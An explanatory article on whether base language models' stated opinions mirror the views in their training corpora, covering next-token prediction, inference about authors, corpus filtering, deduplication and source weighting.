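# Do Language Model Opinions Mirror the Training Corpus?

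## Base models, fine-tuned models and the idea that opinions mirror the training text

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about matters of opinion, like whether abortion should be legal or whether immigration helps a country. A common explanation for the answers is that a model repeats the mix of views in its training text. Later training, which turns the raw model into an assistant, may move the answers toward the views of particular groups.

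Researchers can study this with opinion polls, because thousands of people have already answered the questions. In July 2021 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked Americans whether a decline in the share of people belonging to an organized religion is good or bad for society. Respondents could choose from five answers between "very good" and "very bad", or decline to answer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) includes this question among about 1,500 collected for use on language models.

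To ask a model a multiple-choice question, a researcher writes out the question and its five answers, labeled A to E, and stops where the reply should begin. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The researcher keeps only the probabilities of the five letters and rescales them to add up to 100%. If A received 6% and the five letters together received 50%, A counts as 12%. The rescaled percentages are the model's opinion distribution.

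Suppose the researcher does this twice, once with a raw model and once with the assistant that its developers made from it. These figures are invented, to show the form such a result takes:

| Answer | Raw (base) model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Very good for society | 12% | 2% |
| Somewhat good | 20% | 9% |
| Neither good nor bad | 30% | 86% |
| Somewhat bad | 22% | 2% |
| Very bad | 16% | 1% |

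A chatbot user would see only one reply, but a researcher with the whole column can measure how far it is from the poll. Entropy, which measures how evenly answers are spread over the options, is high in the left column and low in the right.

Part of such a gap can come from how researchers prompt the models. A base model only continues text. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave base models an interview transcript that stopped where the participant's reply should start, and told fine-tuned models to simulate someone taking a survey.

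### How developers make a base model and an assistant

Models handle text in tokens, short strings of characters that are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. Developers train a model on a corpus, a body of text that usually includes web pages, books, news articles, forum threads and computer code. Much of the web text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *From Bias to Positionality* (2026), the archive became a shared base for language models as a "representative selection of the internet", although nobody built it for that purpose. Someone still has to decide which sites and languages to include, and whether to keep hate speech or political rhetoric.

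Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make that token slightly more likely in that context. The largest runs repeat this process over trillions of tokens. No one marks passages as right or wrong, so the model is trained to predict a manifesto and its rebuttal in the same way.

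A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. Pretraining teaches it about opinions because they help it predict text. For example, it can better predict how an angry letter about property taxes will end if it has inferred which side the writer is on. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue similarly in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting the next post in a web forum means simulating the people in the thread, including their goals, personalities and writing styles.

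Training after pretraining is called post-training, or fine-tuning, and usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example prompts paired with the answers they want, often written by people. In preference training, human raters or other models compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they judged better. One version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate model to predict the raters' scores, then uses the predicted scores to train the language model. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without the separate model.

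Different people influence a language model at each stage of its development. Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a policy brief on the study by Santurkar and colleagues, lists three groups whose input shapes a model: the internet users who wrote the training text, the crowd workers who gave feedback, and the developers who made the major decisions about data and training. Only the internet users write the ordinary text of the corpus, though developers choose what goes into it.

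The distinction between base and fine-tuned models is not entirely sharp. Marks and colleagues point out that a base model will act as a rough assistant if its prompt looks like the transcript of a conversation with an assistant. Its answer to a poll question therefore depends on who seems to be speaking. It may answer differently when continuing a church newsletter than when continuing a student paper, so any opinion attributed to it is its opinion under a particular prompt.

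### What a stated opinion is

A stated opinion is a model's answer to an opinion question, whether or not the model believes anything. Santurkar and colleagues use the term "LM opinions" for brevity, but say in a footnote that they do not think models have opinions of their own. They see the answers as reflecting the opinions of the people involved in designing the models.

Marks and colleagues instead think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs to the network itself, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, the character whose lines the network produces, much as a reader can discuss what a character in a novel believes. This disagreement matters for other purposes, but the percentages in the table above would be the same on either view.

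Calling an answer a stated opinion also doesn't imply that the model would give the same answer in other settings. A model that picks "somewhat bad" from a list may write something quite different when a user raises the subject in conversation, and it may change its pick when the options are reordered. An answer that changes with the order of the options is still a stated opinion, but it isn't very informative. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether multiple-choice leanings show up in ordinary dialogue.

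### The mirror hypothesis and the diffuse account

The mirror hypothesis is the claim that a base model's stated opinions follow the relative frequency of authors and viewpoints in its corpus. If seven in ten passages that take a side on rent control favour it, the base model should favour it by about the same margin. On a weaker reading, more support for a view in the corpus only has to bring more support in the model's answers. The two readings need different evidence, because a model could track every shift in its corpus and still overstate the majority view each time, which would fit the weaker reading but contradict the stronger one.

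The hypothesis that a model's opinions mirror its training text concerns base models. A chatbot whose answers look nothing like the opinions in the corpus does not refute it, since post-training may have changed those answers.

Writers sometimes treat the idea that model opinions mirror the training text as settled when it is not, perhaps because developers train base models to match their corpus. Santurkar and colleagues offered it as a possibility, writing that base models might "mimic similar pools of human writers" because they learned from snapshots of the internet. Their study compared models with poll respondents and did not count the views in any corpus. Yet *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a paper about training text and animal welfare, cites the study as having shown that model opinions "reflect the demographic skew of training data". *From Bias to Positionality* is more careful,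 calling the corpus a strong determinant of how a model operates but conceding that how this happens is not always clear.

The diffuse account concerns the separate question of how many documents shape a model's broad traits. It holds that these traits come from small contributions by very many documents rather than from a few documents. This contrast comes from research that traces a model's behaviour back to its training text. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses a statistical method to estimate how a model's parameters, and hence its outputs, would change if one more passage were added to the training set. Estimates for each passage can show whether influence is spread over many passages or concentrated in a handful.

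Another view is that a few well-placed documents decide how a model treats a subject. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines a possible example, in which a small group of volunteers made 125 edits to Wikipedia articles, adding sourced material on animal welfare. Wikipedia is a natural place to look for such an effect because most large corpora include it and developers tend to give it more weight than ordinary web pages.

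Either the mirror hypothesis or the diffuse account could be true without the other. If millions of documents each influence a model slightly, but encyclopedia articles influence it more than forum posts because developers repeat them during training, then the influence is diffuse and the model's opinions still won't match a plain count of the documents. A model could also give the same split of opinion as its corpus because a few widely copied articles report that split as a poll result, in which case the match doesn't come from diffuse influence.

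These accounts also predict different experimental results. On the diffuse account, deleting a hundred documents from a corpus of billions and retraining the model should barely change its broad political leaning, no matter which documents were deleted. If the leaning depends on a few documents, deleting the right hundred would change it. The mirror hypothesis predicts that a model's answers follow the proportions of views in the corpus, so replacing a large share of the passages on one side with passages on the other should shift the answers the same way.

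### The public, the authors and the documents

A model's opinions could mirror at least three things: the opinions of the general public, those of the people who wrote the training text, or those in the text itself, with each document counted once. These can differ widely.

A town of 1,000 adults splits evenly over a new bypass. A hundred of them write about it online, 60 in favour and 40 against. The supporters post once each, while the opponents are angrier and post six times each, which makes 60 posts for the bypass and 240 against. Support is 50% among the town's adults, 60% among the people who posted and 20% among the posts. A model that learned from these posts and gave the bypass 20% support would mirror the posts but understate support among both the townspeople and the people who posted.

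The balance of opinion in a corpus depends on whether you count documents or words. If supporters wrote 20% of the posts but averaged 2,000 words each, while opponents averaged 100, supporters would have written 83% of the words. Length matters because pretraining goes through a corpus token by token. Developers may also repeat some sources and filter out others, so the text a model trains on can have a different balance again.

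A document does not always express its author's view. A reporter quotes people on both sides, and a novelist may write convincing dialogue for a bigoted character. Plenty of text about disputed subjects takes no stance for or against anything. Counting authors by party or age is therefore a rough substitute for counting stances, and the errors may not cancel out.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with both the surveyed public and documents from training corpora. One question, from a survey on US Supreme Court cases, asked whether states may ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court had ruled against the ban, and 53.6% of respondents agreed with the Court, including 77.4% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats. A model that gave the Court's side 54% would match the public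 as a whole but neither party, so how well a model matches people's opinions depends on which group is chosen for comparison.

The Pew survey that Grief-Albert and colleagues used dates from 2019, while their models' training corpora run to 2024 or 2025. If people changed their minds in between, a model could match its corpus but not the poll.

A difference between a base model's answers and a poll of American adults is not by itself evidence against the mirror hypothesis, because the people who write on the internet are not a random sample of American adults. A close match does not prove the hypothesis either. Testing it properly requires some measurement of the corpus.

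### Why the source of the opinions matters

The number of people who use these systems is one reason to care. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for that company alone. Even a slight lean on a contested subject reaches many readers, most of whom cannot tell whether it came from the internet at large or from a decision inside a company.

Some researchers and companies have also begun to use models in place of survey respondents, which *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) calls silicon sampling. A researcher describes a person to the model, asks it to answer as that person would, and repeats this until there are enough answers to treat as a poll. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling confirms that some companies do this and says that Pew interviews only real people. In *Responsible AI Integration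 in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research accepts some uses of synthetic answers, such as checking a questionnaire before people see it, but treats full replacement of respondents as particularly risky. One of its concerns is that training corpora are "massive but not necessarily representative".

If the mirror hypothesis holds, a silicon sample drawn from a base model is in effect a survey of the people who wrote the corpus. Pollsters can correct a lopsided sample by weighting, provided they know who is in it. If post-training has reshaped the model's answers, knowing who wrote the corpus would not be enough to correct them.

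The source of a model's opinions determines how a developer can change them. If they come mostly from the corpus, the developer has to change the text and repeat at least part of pretraining, the most expensive stage. Some developers have chosen their text with a viewpoint in mind from the start. *From Bias to Positionality* gives the example of Te Hiku Media, whose Māori language models use a corpus that the community governs. If the opinions come mostly from post-training, a company could change them far more cheaply, with different example answers, raters or instructions to the raters. Outsiders often cannot tell which case applies to a commercial model because, as Xu and colleagues note, many developers disclose very little about their training data, in some cases not even its size.

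## What next-word prediction implies about a model's opinions

Pretraining pushes a base model's predictions toward the frequencies in its corpus. This follows from simple mathematics, and it explains much of the appeal of the mirror hypothesis. Whether the model's opinions also reflect the corpus depends on which frequencies are relevant to an opinion question, and these are usually not the frequencies of the corpus as a whole.

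### Why training favours corpus frequencies

Pretraining scores each prediction by its cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over the corpus as far as it can.

Suppose the words "The new bypass is a" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed 70 times by "mistake" and 30 times by "blessing". If nothing else distinguishes the 100 passages, the model has to make the same prediction each time. Call the probability it gives to "mistake" p, and let "blessing" have the rest. The average loss is then

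−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

If p is the probability the model gives the more common word, the average loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.61 when p is 0.7 and 0.76 when p is 0.9. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), and the only solution is p = 0.7, the word's frequency in the corpus. If the model always gave the more common word a probability of 1, the loss would become infinite the first time "blessing" appeared.

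The same holds for any number of continuations. If token i follows a context in a fraction f_i of cases and the model gives it probability p_i, the average loss is −Σ f_i ln p_i. This equals the entropy of the corpus frequencies, which the model cannot change, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when every p_i equals f_i and positive otherwise. Izzo (2026) points out in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* that matching the frequencies is the best solution for a model that can represent any function of its input. Real models have a limited number of parameters and may not be able to match every frequency.

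A bigger problem for opinions is that most contexts occur only once. In a random sample of contexts from the corpus that Izzo studied, at most about 1% would be short enough to recur. A pollster's question, with its exact wording and lettered options, may not occur in the corpus at all. If it doesn't, the model has no frequency to match and has to generalise from text that resembles the prompt.

### Averaging over kinds of author

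One way to describe this generalisation is to imagine an ideal predictor that does not know who is writing and averages over the possibilities:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(g | question) × P(answer | g, question), summed over author types g

The vertical bar means "given", and "question" stands for the whole prompt, including its layout. The first factor, P(g | question), is the probability that an author of type g wrote a text that starts with the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the share of the corpus those authors wrote, multiplied by how often their texts start with the prompt. If the prompt looks like a questionnaire, a group that wrote a tenth of the corpus but most of its questionnaires would therefore count for far more than a tenth. The second factor, P(answer | g, question), is how often authors of type g give this answer in texts that start with the prompt.

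*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a more general version of this formula that averages over "latent concepts". These are hidden properties of a document, such as being a short biography, and can include the type of author. The derivation assumes that the model fits the pretraining text exactly, so the formula describes what a perfect predictor would output, not how close a real network comes to it.

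In a hypothetical corpus, 100 authors write about a policy. Sixty support it and write one document each, and 40 oppose it and write three each, for a total of 180 documents. Twenty-five of these use a question-and-answer format, 20 by supporters and 5 by opponents.

| What is counted | Support for the policy |
|---|---|
| Authors | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| All documents | 60 of 180 (33%) |
| Documents laid out as questions with answers | 20 of 25 (80%) |
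| All other documents | 40 of 155 (26%) |

A survey-style prompt looks like the 25 documents with questions and answers, where the probability that the author is a supporter is 0.8. Supporters always endorse the policy and opponents never do, so the best prediction is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, or 80% support, although supporters wrote only a third of the documents in the corpus. If the prompt instead looked like the opening of an ordinary blog post, the best prediction for the same model and corpus would be 26%.

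Next-word prediction implies that a model's opinions should follow a conditional frequency, the share of support for a view in text like the prompt, rather than the average across the whole corpus. This makes the mirror hypothesis harder to refute, since a model that supports a view 80% of the time when 33% of its corpus does may be doing what its training favours. Researchers could also defend the hypothesis unfairly by picking a slice that fits, because some part of a large corpus will match almost any answer. A test is much more informative if the researcher chooses the slice before looking at the model's answers.

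### How models infer who is writing

The formula would be of little use if models could not tell one kind of author from another. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that they learn to do this without author labels because it helps them predict text, as with the angry letter about property taxes.

Andreas demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed one set of statements, A, another third believed a different set, B, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article was a list of ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels, then had it generate new ones. Of these, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both. The network had preserved the authors' proportions while keeping individual articles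 consistent. After five tokens, a simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for A articles, 89% of what the network generated was A-type.

Real text is messier, but Andreas describes a similar result from a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One of its neurons came to track whether a review was positive or negative, and predicted this with 92% accuracy. Forcing the neuron to an extreme value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

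Because the prediction depends on who probably wrote the text, a few words can change it a great deal. Suppose a slogan appears in 18 of the supporters' 60 documents and 2 of the opponents' 120. Before the slogan appears, the best prediction for a document of unknown type is 33% support. Afterward, it is 18 out of 20, or 90%. A rare view can dominate the prediction in the same way once a prompt expresses it. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins by asserting that root vegetables are sentient. Very few authors believe this, but a good predictor has to continue the text as one of them would.

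Andreas also concludes that when a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold any belief about a disputed statement. The model has a range of possible authors, and each word it generates narrows that range for the words that follow. Marks and colleagues build on a similar idea in their persona selection model of post-training.

A model could infer the author correctly and still get the proportions wrong. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) contrasts averaging over all hidden possibilities with selecting only the most probable one. In the policy example, averaging gives 80% support on a survey-style prompt. Selecting only "supporter" would give 100%, which would satisfy only the weaker reading of the mirror hypothesis.

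### Do base models reproduce the frequencies?

Izzo tested this directly on Pythia, a family of open base models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Their training corpus, the Pile, is public, so Izzo could count what followed each of roughly 84,000 contexts and compare the counts with the models' predictions. Izzo measured the difference as total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For 20% of the contexts, the distance was at most 0.0056, a nearly perfect match. Agreement generally improved as models got larger and trained for longer.

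The close matches were mostly computer code and standard templates that have only one likely continuation. Many of the worst mismatches came from contexts that occur only once or twice in the corpus, which is too few to show what else could have followed. The more troubling mismatches involved contexts that occur at least 10,000 times and have many plausible continuations. Among these, the distance between the model's probabilities and the corpus frequencies rose with the entropy of the corpus frequencies, with a rank correlation of +0.81 in the largest model (+1 would mean identical orderings). When the models' predictions didn't match the corpus, they tended to spread probability too widely.

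An opinion question also has several plausible answers, so this finding gives some reason to doubt the mirror hypothesis. But it may not fully apply to polls. Some of Izzo's difficult contexts had as much entropy as a choice among 300 equally likely tokens, whereas a poll question offers about five answers. The fit was also better for longer inputs, and survey prompts are fairly long.

Evidence from calibration is more encouraging. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran over 650 experiments with trivia and mathematics questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models,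 including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

Their explanation extends the argument about loss from single tokens to meanings. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but only 60% accurate, lowering its confidence on all of them would reduce the loss. Pretraining should make this easy improvement if the model can tell from the question how its own answers will be distributed. Reasoning step by step before answering breaks this condition, and base models that did so on mathematics problems were poorly calibrated. A model trained with DPO was also poorly calibrated, while a version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed closer to the base model. Supervised fine-tuning still uses cross-entropy loss, but preference training does not, so there is no reason to expect a model to keep matching corpus frequencies after preference training.

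A model's calibration on factual questions is only indirect evidence about its opinions, because factual questions have correct answers and calibration is an average over many questions. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Similarly, a model could be calibrated over a thousand questions and still misjudge the split of opinion on each one.

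Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, come closer by comparing shares in a corpus with shares in a model's output. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents from Dolma, the training corpus of the open model OLMo 7B, and measured how often sentences mentioning the occupation use female rather than male words. They then had the base model and two fine-tuned versions continue phrases such as "On a typical day, the carpenter" and counted the same words in more than three million responses.

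The base model's shares correlated strongly with the corpus, so occupations with more women in the text generally had more women in the output. But the female share in the output was 8.5 percentage points below the corpus on average, and 15.7 points below for farming, fishing and forestry. After supervised fine-tuning it was 10.5 points above the corpus, and after DPO 27.1 points above, although the fine-tuned models also received differently worded prompts. The base model's results support the weaker reading of the mirror hypothesis over the stronger one, at least if the whole corpus is the right comparison. Stories that begin "On a typical day, the carpenter" may well contain fewer women than all sentences about carpenters, in which case some of the gap would arise because the model matched stories of that kind rather than the whole corpus.

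### Style in outputs and in the corpus

The choice of comparison matters even more in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026), which studies style. Mahapatra measured 24 features, including semicolons, bullet points and phrases like "delve into", in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models (five base, five instruction-tuned and three commercial). The prompts were 15 requests for expository writing, such as an analysis of remote work. For comparison, Mahapatra counted the same features in samples of 100,000 documents from the Pile or Dolma.

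On average across the models, 19.9 of the 24 features differed from their corpus rate by more than 10%. Headers appeared on average about 170 times as often as in the corpus, bullet points about 30 times as often, and semicolons 3% as often. In the base models, between 15 and 20 features differed by more than 10%. Mahapatra found no statistically significant difference between base models and their fine-tuned versions, but this is weak evidence that fine-tuning has no effect. In one of the four pairs, the average ratio to the corpus rate rose from 8 in the base model to 105 in the fine-tuned version, and the difference was still not significant because the features varied so much.

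These results may be weaker evidence against frequency matching than they appear. Mahapatra attributes them partly to "context shift": a request for an essay draws on the expository part of the corpus, where headers and lists are common, while the comparison uses the whole corpus. The same distinction explains the gap between 80% and 33% in the policy example. A fairer test would compare the outputs with essays from the corpus. Mahapatra also argues that lists and headers sustain themselves, since a text that has started a list tends to continue it.

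Two other design choices push the results in the same direction. Mahapatra used the Pile as a substitute for the training corpora of models whose developers have not released them, and Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, had the fewest mismatched features. Mahapatra also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and any temperature below 1 makes the more likely tokens even more likely. At 0.7, an 80–20 split between two tokens becomes 88–12, even if the model has learned the corpus frequency perfectly.

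Long outputs can drift from the corpus even without such a setting. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. Human text stays about equally predictable from beginning to end, but the entropy of the models' text rose as it got longer, probably because a model occasionally produces an odd token and then has to continue from it. Larger models were hardly better on ordinary prose. Developers usually suppress unlikely tokens to keep the text coherent, which makes it less varied. This is a reason to measure opinions by the probabilities of short answers rather than by counting views in long generated essays.

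### Predictions, and what could break them

If base models match conditional frequencies, the first three of these results should follow. The last comes from the diffuse account.

1. Base models trained on similar corpora give similar answers to the same prompt.
2. Across issues, a model's stances track the stances in the relevant part of its corpus.
3. Changing the mix of views in the corpus and retraining changes the answers in the same direction.
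4. No small set of documents accounts for a model's broad leaning.

Agreement between models is the easiest of these to check and the least informative. Izzo compared Pythia models trained on the same corpus, but with different random starting values and the text in a different order. At the larger sizes, two such models differed less from each other than from the corpus frequencies, so they had largely made the same mistakes. Two base models can therefore agree on an opinion question without either matching its corpus.

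Disagreement is hard to interpret too, because developers can weight the same sources differently. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that web text makes up over 95% of the tokens for the open OLMo 2 models and Wikipedia less than 0.1%. The Pile's builders deliberately repeated some sources, and *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counts 139 million of the Pile's documents in clusters of duplicates. A test of whether a model's stances track its corpus therefore has to count each document as many times as the model saw it.

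That count may be too low for repeated text. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that the rate at which models reproduce a passage rises faster than the number of copies. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models reproduce a passage that occurs ten times, on average, 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that removing duplicates cut word-for-word copying about tenfold. A widely syndicated editorial might therefore influence a model much more than its share of the training text would suggest.

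The factor of 1,000 is probably a poor guide to opinions, though. To reproduce a 100-token passage, the model must get every token right, so making each token just 7% more likely makes the whole passage nearly 900 times as likely. A poll answer is a single token, so the same change would barely affect it.

Limited capacity could keep a model's answers from reflecting the mix of views in its training data. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models to see how many they would memorise. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when the share was 30%, but about 80% of them when it was 40%. Larger models began memorising biographies at lower shares. Gu and colleagues compare the model to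 someone packing a knapsack, who leaves an item out entirely until it is worth more than what it would displace.

If opinions work this way, adding text on one side of an issue might have no effect at first and then change the answers abruptly. But opinions are probably easier to learn than biographies, because thousands of documents can share one stance, while every invented person has a separate birth date. A researcher who changes the mix should still try several proportions, because a larger change might have an effect even if a small one doesn't.

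Prompt format could make all four predictions fail. Xie and colleagues note that prompts made by joining separate examples are unlike natural text. They prove that an ideal predictor can still work out what the examples have in common if each gives enough evidence to outweigh the unusual format. A single survey question with lettered options gives little evidence about who is answering, so the model may rely on format-related habits, such as a preference for the letter A. Two models trained on the same corpus could then give different answers, and changes to the corpus might not change the answers.

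Format could also let a few documents have a large effect. In the policy example, only 25 of the 180 documents look like a survey. If five of the question-and-answer texts that support the policy opposed it instead, support in the whole corpus would fall only from 33% to 31%, but the best answer to a survey-style prompt would fall from 80% to 60%. So few documents should have much less effect on a broad leaning measured over many issues and several kinds of prompt.

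## Who wrote the training text and which views it contains

No one has a full record of who wrote a training corpus. Web pages rarely give an author's age, income or party, and Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, considered it both infeasible and ethically questionable to identify authors from their text. Researchers have instead studied which websites a corpus draws on, what its filters remove, and which side a sample of its documents takes.

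### How a crawl becomes a corpus

Most large corpora begin with Common Crawl. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that this web archive holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion every month. The archive leaves out people who share their opinions only in conversation or private messages, as well as newspapers that block the crawler. Developers then discard most of the archived text, because much of it is privacy policies, stray code, pornography or hate speech.

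Filtering removed 89% of the English text from the April 2019 crawl that Google researchers used to make C4. According to a 2021 audit by Dodge and colleagues, the pages that software identified as English held 1.4 trillion tokens. Cleaning rules reduced this to 198 billion by removing, among other things, lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. The researchers also dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms, which left 156 billion tokens.

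Dodge and colleagues found that the word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. They estimated each document's dialect with a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. Less than a third of the removed documents were in groups of mainly sexual pages. Others concerned medicine or law, including debates on same-sex marriage.

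After filtering, 0.07% of C4's documents were in African American English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) extended the count to 12 open corpora. They found shares between 0.007% and 0.18%, except in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text and had 0.0009%. These figures may be too high. When native speakers read about 1,000 of the C4 texts that the classifier had labeled African American English, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The classifier presumably also misses some genuine examples.

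Filters can differ in which groups they affect most. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four common filters had flagged. Among these, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged 3.5% and 5.7%, respectively. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. These results concern text about a group, which its members may not have written.

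### Which pages count as high quality

Developers also try to select the better-written part of the web. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, then used its scores to choose which pages to keep. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. They did not know who wrote each article, but they could match each school to census data for its area.

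Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. With other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values was associated with a 1-percentage-point rise in a newspaper's average score, as was a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Newspapers in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher in a raw comparison, but this may only be because those counties tend to be urban and educated.

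An article's subject mattered much more. Opinion pieces entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. A filter like this would probably leave a corpus with proportionally more political commentary and less personal testimony, whichever side the writers were on. It would not select for accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that quality filters also leave most toxic text in the corpus.

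*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied who writes web text, using the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl. Three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among the individuals, the most common occupations were in the arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. The researchers also ran ten filters on one other page from each site. A GPT-3-style filter kept 38% of pages by news correspondents when set to keep the top tenth of all pages, and dropped 33% of pages by home inspectors when set to drop the bottom tenth.

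Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Filters meant to select English text also affected regions unevenly. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe, partly because many of the Asian pages mixed English with another language. The study did not measure race or gender, and it missed people who write only on forums or social media.

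Some newer corpora use a language model's judgments of quality to select text. FineWeb-Edu's filter, for example, was trained on ratings of educational value by Llama 3 70B Instruct, a fine-tuned model (*SmolLM2*, 2025). One model's ratings can therefore determine which human writing later models are trained on. The filter's decisions also depend partly on style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) found that reformatting documents to look like Wikipedia reversed the decision for about 7% of them.

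### Duplicates and the weight of each source

If 300 newspapers print the same agency story, thorough deduplication leaves one copy. This can change a corpus a great deal. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that over half the documents in some mixed corpora have at least one duplicate. But deduplication is often partial. The builders of FineWeb, the larger corpus behind FineWeb-Edu, removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online for years can appear many times. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, and removing duplicates across crawls would leave 58 million.

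Developers then decide how much each source contributes to training. Dodge and colleagues report that GPT-3's training mix was 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% pages linked from Reddit, 8% from each of two sets of books, and 3% English Wikipedia. The filtered crawl held about 400 billion tokens, while *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) counts about 4.3 billion in Wikipedia. A Wikipedia passage therefore counted several times as much as a passage of the same length from the crawl.

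Developers usually choose these weights for reasons unrelated to opinion. The SmolLM2 team chose 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% of a more conversational web corpus because that mix did well on tests of knowledge and common sense. The weights can still change the attitudes in the text. In C4 paragraphs containing the word "Jewish", Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs containing "Arab". This gap was 7.5 points across C4, but 4.5 points in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles.

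### What is known about the authors

Researchers know most about who writes a few prominent sources. Gururangan and colleagues gathered earlier findings on several of them. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and urban, and a small number of them write most of the content. Members of racial minorities made up 17% of US newsroom staff in 2018, compared with 37% of the population.

Reddit's users influenced GPT-3's corpus mainly by choosing pages rather than writing them. In 2016, 71% of them were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of the collection of Reddit-linked pages that OpenAI used for GPT-2, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most.

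The writers' locations are harder to establish, because many websites rent space in foreign data centres. Dodge and colleagues found that US servers hosted 51.3% of a sample of C4's pages. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Gaps this large probably reflect real differences in where the writers are. The gaps between languages are larger still. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports that the multilingual version of C4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese.

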